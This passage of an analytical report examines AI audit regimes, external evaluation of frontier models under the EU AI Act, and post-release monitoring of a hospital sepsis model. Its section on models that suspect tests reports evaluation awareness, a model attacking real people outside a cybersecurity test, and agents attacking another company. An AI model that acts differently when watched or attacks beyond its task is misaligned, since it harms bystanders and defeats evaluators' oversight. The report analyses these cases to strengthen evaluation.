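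The AI Act does roughly that. Its exceptions for minor tasks restore some discretion, but providers must register any system they exempt, so outsiders will be able to question the decision. Outsiders will not see a product that is never registered because its provider wrongly believes it is outside the list altogether.

Payment creates a conflict of interest under both laws, because an auditor who is too critical may lose the client. New York's ban on financial interests still allows the client to pay the fee. The DSA goes further by barring auditors that have recently sold the platform other services related to the audited matters, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. However, the platform itself must verify its auditor's independence and competence, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains.

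Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them, but this does not determine the result. X paid FTI and still received a critical report, possibly because X complied less well than others. The danger is not limited to software. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found false data from both companies and outside auditors. To reduce the conflict, the authority could assign the auditors and pay them from a fee charged to all the companies. Companies could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, but they might get one who knew little about their business.

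Changing who pays auditors would achieve little without better criteria. An auditor with no financial ties to Facebook would still need to know what "frequently" means, and one in New York would still calculate a ratio that ignores whether applicants are suitable. Even with better criteria, someone would need to check the audits. New York State's review was valuable because a second team looked at the same companies and could show what the first had missed. TÜV Rheinland's failure to detect the fraud at PIP suggests that audits need this kind of check even in an established industry.

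### Whether audits improve with practice

Defenders of these laws can reasonably reply that the audits are new, and that financial auditors also needed companies to audit before they could develop common methods. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but believe it is building some of this auditing capacity. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

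The DSA reports have had a similar benefit. They revealed that Facebook's threshold for "frequently" was seven violations, so a researcher, a regulator or a rival auditor can now argue that it should be three. Holznagel expects auditors to disagree about what the law requires, and regards this as an advantage because the disagreements can help settle its meaning.

But repeating audits does not guarantee progress. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Nearly all the successors used the same auditor and the same type of data, and some seemed to cover the same period. Employers or auditors also often replaced the old report at the same web address, which made it harder to see what had changed. The researchers recommend a public archive of all audits in a standard format. It would be cheap and would let outsiders compare auditors and notice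 any that never fail anyone.

It is too early to say whether the DSA audits are improving. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work for KPMG, write that the second round revealed challenges, including with transparency. A clearer sign of progress would be an auditor that rejected a platform's definition of a legal duty, explained why, and was hired again the following year.

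## External evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require them to involve outside evaluators. A voluntary code of practice adds that requirement, with exceptions. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, mainly because of promises they had made in the United States. The first of these assessments gave the public information it could not otherwise have obtained, but the companies still control much of what evaluators may examine and publish. Evaluation is also difficult because the models often suspect that they are being tested and may act differently when they do.

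### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools" but names none. One of the Act's recitals mentions both internal and independent external testing, so a provider could argue that its own tests are enough.

The Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four steps:

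1. The company identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, using research and past incidents as well as tests of the model, and estimates how large the risk is.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written beforehand.
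4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The company must complete this process before it puts the model on the market. During development and after release, it also runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests can be automated.

Each company sets its own criteria in step 3, so two companies could set different limits for the same danger and both follow the Code. Each must justify its criteria in a document called a Safety and Security Framework, where it also estimates when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. A maker of hiring software doesn't have to make such a forecast.

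A company that signs the Code owes the AI Office three kinds of report:

- its framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming or updating it
- a report on each model, describing how the company assessed and reduced the risks
- reports on serious incidents, within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

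Companies publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to reduce risks.

### When a company needs an outside evaluator

The Code requires independent external evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, a company does not need external evaluators if the model is comparable to one that has already proved safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

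The first exception saves work when a company releases a slightly changed version of an older model. However, the Code bases similarity partly on benchmark results, and the most common benchmarks contain no questions on some of the risks, such as evading human oversight. Two models with the same scores could therefore differ in how much they pose those risks.

The other exception reflects a shortage of evaluators. A handful of organisations do most of this work, and several of them work for more than one of the large developers. But "reasonable efforts" to find one is a vague standard. A company that started looking two weeks before release would probably find them all busy, and the AI Office would have to judge whether it had looked early enough.

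The company must also give evaluators "adequate access". The Future of Life Institute lists the Code's examples:

| Kind of access | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Activations | The signals inside the model while it produces an answer |
| Gradients | How a small change inside the model would change its output |
| Logits | The score the model gives each possible next word |
| Chains of thought | The text in which the model works through a problem before answering |
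| The version with the fewest safety measures | What the model could do if somebody removed its safeguards |

This is much more access than an ordinary customer gets. Because these are examples and not a minimum, a company can still argue that less is adequate for a particular test.

### What signing the Code is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Many of the signatories are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many of the most capable models the safety and security chapter covers.

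The Commission has confirmed that the Code of Practice is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show this by other adequate means.

That promise is weaker than a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Parliament points out that the Code lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard, although the Commission presents the two as comparable. No harmonised standard exists for these models. A signatory that followed every step could still face a finding that its evaluation was inadequate. In practice, an authority that helped to shape the Code and chairs the signatories' task force would find it awkward to punish a company for following it.

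### The AI Office since August 2026

According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. It is unclear whether the office has used these powers against a provider. It can request documents from a company without announcing the request, so a lack of public cases would not show that the powers are unused.

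The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains who within a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The Code separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report compares these with practice in other safety-critical industries and produces a checklist. The checklist is easy for the office to enforce, but it covers the organisation rather than the model, so it has the same limits as a quality management standard.

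### METR at Anthropic

External evaluators gained their most extensive access so far independently of the Code. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

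EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and a place to work, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within them.

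Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners represent an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic plans to make proposals by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

METR published its first assessment under these conditions on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models improve very quickly has less time to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and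 AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Stating such wide ranges makes an evaluator more believable, though a regulator would find a single figure easier to use.

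The access also revealed that Anthropic's public account differed from its internal one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was not false, but it left out most of this uncertainty, and readers could not have known that without access to the private version.

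### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But readers still cannot check the conclusion. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the remaining evidence was complete.

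An earlier exercise went more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, with a few exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Part of the difference is probably due to the subject, since the later assessment dealt with a company's research methods, which are more commercially sensitive.

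The Act requires the AI Office to keep a provider's documents confidential, so the provider could show it material withheld from the public without benefiting rivals. The Office could ask for the evidence behind a redacted passage if it needed it to check compliance with Article 55.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work with the company. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

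| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Findings from conversations with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
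| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. If all six worked full time, that would be about two person-years, compared with roughly half a person-year for METR's assessment at Anthropic. But the evaluators at OpenAI have much narrower subjects, and two person-years on one subject may achieve more than the same time spread over a whole company.

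Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed public terms for an external evaluation. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought, and review selected tests and safety documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

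Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, and METR accepted none from Anthropic. This avoids one of the conflicts of interest found in New York's hiring audits and the audits of large platforms. Both organizations received free computing power for the work. OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, so it has some influence over who examines it.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because companies usually use their newest models internally before selling them, and outsiders know least about these models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may well act on them, but the list of recipients doesn't include the public or the AI Office. A model that a company never sells or builds into a product may also fall outside Article 55.

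Critics wanted evaluators to have more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff need to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

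Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right, since one of the evaluators says the same. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which is a fair description because the assessment's main readers are OpenAI's engineers. The assessment may still make the models safer, but it would be a poor substitute for an independent evaluation under the Code.

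The four agreements focus on particular training runs, tests and safeguards, so none is obviously the kind of evaluation the Code requires. A provider would need to show separately that qualified outsiders had assessed each new model for each systemic risk.

### How much access is enough

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release, by sending it questions and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little. It distinguishes three kinds of access: "black-box" access, limited to questions and answers; "white-box" access to a model's parameters and internal signals; and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

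One argument for giving external evaluators deeper access to a model is efficiency. An evaluator who can only ask questions has to guess which ones will make the model fail. With access to the model's gradients, the evaluator can calculate which changes to a question are most likely to cause a failure. An evaluator who can train the model further can also find abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. If a model refuses 1,000 requests for dangerous information, its refusals show that its safeguards worked on those requests but reveal little about what it knows.

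Companies worry that their models could leak if evaluators get deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections, including having evaluators work in secure facilities. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI roughly follow this approach.

White-box access does not reveal how a company behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before a final version of the model existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The example supports Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators, though Apollo hopes to do more of this work itself.

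"External evaluation" can currently mean anything from a week of questions to months inside the company, so a common scale would be useful to a buyer or regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes one with four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

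The agreements at OpenAI would be well below the top of that scale. They are limited in time and subject, and the company decides on requests for more access. METR's access at Anthropic is broader, but an evaluator that depends on the company's tools and data would struggle to detect deliberate deception. PIP used false records to pass eight assessments by TÜV Rheinland, which had a legal role that none of these evaluators has.

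Access does not guarantee a good evaluation either. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, said that evaluators need expertise in the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, since a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one. An evaluation under Article 55 that tests only the bare model could therefore underestimate what customers can do with it.

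### Models that suspect a test

A language model might behave differently during an evaluation if it notices signs in its instructions that the situation is artificial. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

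The figure does not show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and may behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. The figure also covers only tests. If the model suspected a test just as often in its ordinary work, 96% of the time, it could not tell tests from ordinary work, and its behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

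But suspicion can matter a great deal. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases in which it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, the rate in real use will be

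0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

The test would then understate the problem by a factor of six. These rates are hypothetical, and people outside the company could not easily find the real ones, because they would need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluators could analyse only the cases in which the model voiced no suspicion. With 500 test cases, that would leave about 20. A model that misbehaves in 10% of such cases would still have a 12% chance of getting through all 20 without a fault, so a clean result would be weak evidence of good behaviour. The 20 cases might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

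Bad evaluation results are more informative than good ones. During a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

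They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. This is sensible, because the July incident showed that a model can be wrong about whether its situation is real. A provider that dismissed a bad result because "the model knew it was a test" would be relying on the kind of judgement that failed in July.

Good results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The improvement might come from better training or from greater awareness of tests, and these explanations have very different consequences for safety. A score alone cannot show which is correct.

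A company that reports a low rate of misbehaviour to the AI Office should therefore also report how often the model suspected it was being tested, and give separate results for the cases where it did not.

### Whether evaluation changes decisions

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters, which followed a report in the Wall Street Journal. Holding back a finished model is expensive, so this is good evidence that tests can influence a company's decisions. The possibility that the model recognized the tests does not weaken this evidence much, since a model that recognized a test would be more likely to hide a fault than to fake one.

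This case is weaker evidence for external evaluation, because the tests and the standard the model failed were both OpenAI's own. The company could have lowered that standard, and outsiders might never have known. The public is also more likely to learn when a company stops a release than when it accepts a poor result, so one case cannot show how often tests make a difference.

NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. There is no sign yet that the assessment changed a decision about a particular model, though that was not its purpose. Transluce has just begun its six weeks at OpenAI.

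Under the Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again, whether the evidence came from its own staff or from outsiders. The AI Office could check this by asking for the test results behind several planned releases, including those that went ahead, and comparing them with the limits the company set in its framework.

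## Monitoring after release: sepsis alerts in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when outside researchers tested it at one hospital system and found that it missed two thirds of cases. The AI Act is meant to reveal such failures sooner by requiring providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems in use. Monitoring should work fairly well where somebody soon learns whether a prediction was right, but it will work less well where the outcome stays unknown or the provider can't get the deployer's data.

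### What researchers found at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score is high enough. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

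Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it was also little help in finding cases that doctors had overlooked.

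University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to what Epic trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that measure by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers later thought that the data behind the model's scores did contain such suspicions. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. That is fair to Epic, but the model would still have disappointed a hospital that bought it to catch cases earlier.

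### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm and a standard clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

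| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but it still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The 60% excludes some patients, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during that period. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

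Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. For Sepsis-3, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different method and found a drop of at most 0.02. A provider that declares an accuracy figure under the AI Act should therefore state how it defined the outcome and over what period it counted predictions.

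### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give a broader but cruder picture of what happens after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

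*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalls among 903 devices, after a median of 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, though the link was much less certain after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Problems with how people used a device were among the clearest warning signs, and testing the software alone would probably miss them.

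Some of these recalls had causes other than bad predictions. Products that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. The low rate for software is only mildly reassuring, because someone has to notice a fault before a product is recalled. According to research cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, only about 9% of FDA-approved AI healthcare products had a plan for monitoring after release.

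### Why a passed test can stop holding

A model's alerts can become much less reliable even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might alert for 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and give no alert for 90% of those without it (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 patients as sepsis becomes rarer.

| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
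| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

Nearly half the alerts are right in the first case, but only one in seven in the second. A nurse used to the first rate may start to ignore alerts at the second. The provider's test report would still be accurate, since sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The same thing can happen when a provider tests a model in a specialist hospital and sells it to a general one.

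Sensitivity and specificity can also change in practice. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A higher sepsis rate would raise the share of correct alerts if nothing else changed, but patients at these hospitals were harder to assess.

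### The monitoring chain in the AI Act

In the EU, a sepsis model would normally count as a medical device. If it needs a notified body's certificate before sale, it will also be high-risk under the AI Act, and the monitoring duties will apply from August 2028. They form a chain from the software to the authorities:

1. The software records events automatically. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.
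2. Whoever controls the logs keeps them for at least six months. Article 19 sets this duty for providers and Article 26 for deployers.
3. The hospital monitors the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, Article 26 requires it to tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and to stop using the system.
4. The provider collects and analyses data on performance under Article 72, to check whether the system still meets Articles 8 to 15.
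5. The provider reports serious incidents to the authority under Article 73.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data the logs should contain. A sepsis log with only the time of each alert would be of little use. To investigate a missed case, the provider would also need the scores that triggered no alert, the input data and the model version.

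Hospitals may also find it hard to stop using the system. The four health systems in the 2026 comparison could not test both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position needs a fallback, such as regular checks by nurses, before it has to switch the alerts off.

Article 72 requires providers to include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The European Union dropped that requirement in the Digital Omnibus to give providers more flexibility, so the Commission now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Flexibility makes sense because a sepsis model and an exam-scoring program need different plans. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans, and a provider could choose measures that rarely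 reveal a problem.

*SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that calls for a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. A fall in that share from 10% to 2%, as in the table, would leave the AUC unchanged, so it would not meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if "10%" means a relative change, because the fall is eight percentage points.

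### What incident reports can catch

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused it, and always within the Act's deadlines. The authority then has seven days to act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties if the provider doesn't answer it within 24 hours.

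For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because medical device law already requires reports of other serious incidents. A death after a missed sepsis alert would therefore normally be reported under medical device law.

Incident reports work for sudden, obvious failures but are a poor way to notice gradual decline, because even a good model misses some patients. If a hospital has 200 sepsis cases a year and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, missed cases rise from 40 to 80. Each of the 80 looks like an ordinary miss, so the hospital would notice the increase only if someone counted them.

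### How drift detection works

Drift is a change in the data, or in how they relate to the outcome, that makes earlier test results unreliable. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment and patient demographics among the causes, and notes that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic behaved unpredictably during it.

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare predictions with outcomes at regular intervals. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift in five and a half months. This is good evidence for that period, but weak evidence about how the model would perform after a later change, such as the introduction of a new laboratory machine.

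Before the outcomes are known, a provider can check whether the incoming data or the model's output has changed. In the example above, the model flags 170 of every 1,000 patients when 10% have sepsis and 114 when 2% do. The margin of error for 170 is about 23 patients either way, so the provider could detect the drop without knowing who had sepsis.

However, such a signal doesn't show the cause. A count of 130 alerts could mean that sepsis has become rarer, with about 4.3% of patients affected, or that 10% still have it and the model now catches only 40% of them (40 correct and 90 false alerts). Only patients' outcomes can show whether the change is welcome or dangerous. The count could also stay at 170 if the model missed more sick patients but raised more false alarms.

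### When the outcome arrives late or never

Doctors usually find out within days whether a patient has sepsis, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A provider of hiring software can therefore monitor how well the hired people perform, but not how many suitable people the software rejected, which is the figure that matters most for discrimination.

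Outcomes can also mislead when people act on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that this can make a successful medical model look like a failing one. In the example with 100 sepsis patients, 80 of the 170 alerts are correct. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of those 80 patients, the records will show only 40 correct alerts. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 47% to 24%, and sensitivity from 80% to 67%, because the alerts led to effective treatment. A provider that trusted these figures might replace a good model.

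Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many cases the alerts prevented:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (cases prevented / number of alerts)

With 40 prevented cases and 170 alerts, this gives 24% + 24%, which adds up to 47% because both terms are rounded up. The method worked well in the paper's simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works and assumes one prediction per patient, while the Epic model makes a new one every 15 minutes. Another solution is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, which gives data unaffected by the alerts but may put those patients at risk.

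The opposite error can also occur with sepsis. The Sepsis-3 criteria count a patient only if doctors have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps the patient meet the criteria and makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model's introduction.

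### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider that changes the system to fix a problem found through monitoring needs a new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15.

For a system that keeps learning, the provider can describe the updates in advance. It might plan to retrain a sepsis model every month and release the new version only if it still catches 80% of cases in a fixed test. The provider should compare each version with the one that passed the assessment. If each update lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point and the provider compared it only with the previous version, no single drop would look serious, but after 20 updates sensitivity would have fallen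 from 80% to 70%.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a harder case. A hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients get priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations that doctors see. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but the doctors find the explanations useless and want a new assessment.

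Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly and the degree to which it meets them. By this test the hospital has a new system, unless the provider had planned for the changes. This also seems right under the Act, because useless explanations could affect compliance with its rules on transparency and human oversight. Taken literally, though, the test would also make a system new whenever it improved, which might discourage providers from fixing faults. The question also matters to the hospital, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

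Ferrario also asks when two copies of a system count as the same, a question the Act largely leaves to other laws. This matters for the revised Epic model because each health system in the 2026 comparison had trained it on its own patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites. If the site that needed 14 used a threshold of 37 instead, it would miss many more patients. Evidence from one version is therefore a weak basis for approving another.

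The exemption for systems already on the market may also discourage some providers from replacing a poor model with a better one, because doing so could end the exemption.

### Agents that choose their own tools

AI agents make the question harder because their behaviour can change without anyone releasing an update. A recruitment agent might read CVs, search the web, send emails and book interviews, choosing the order itself. It may act differently next month because it has stored new information or another company has changed one of the tools it uses.

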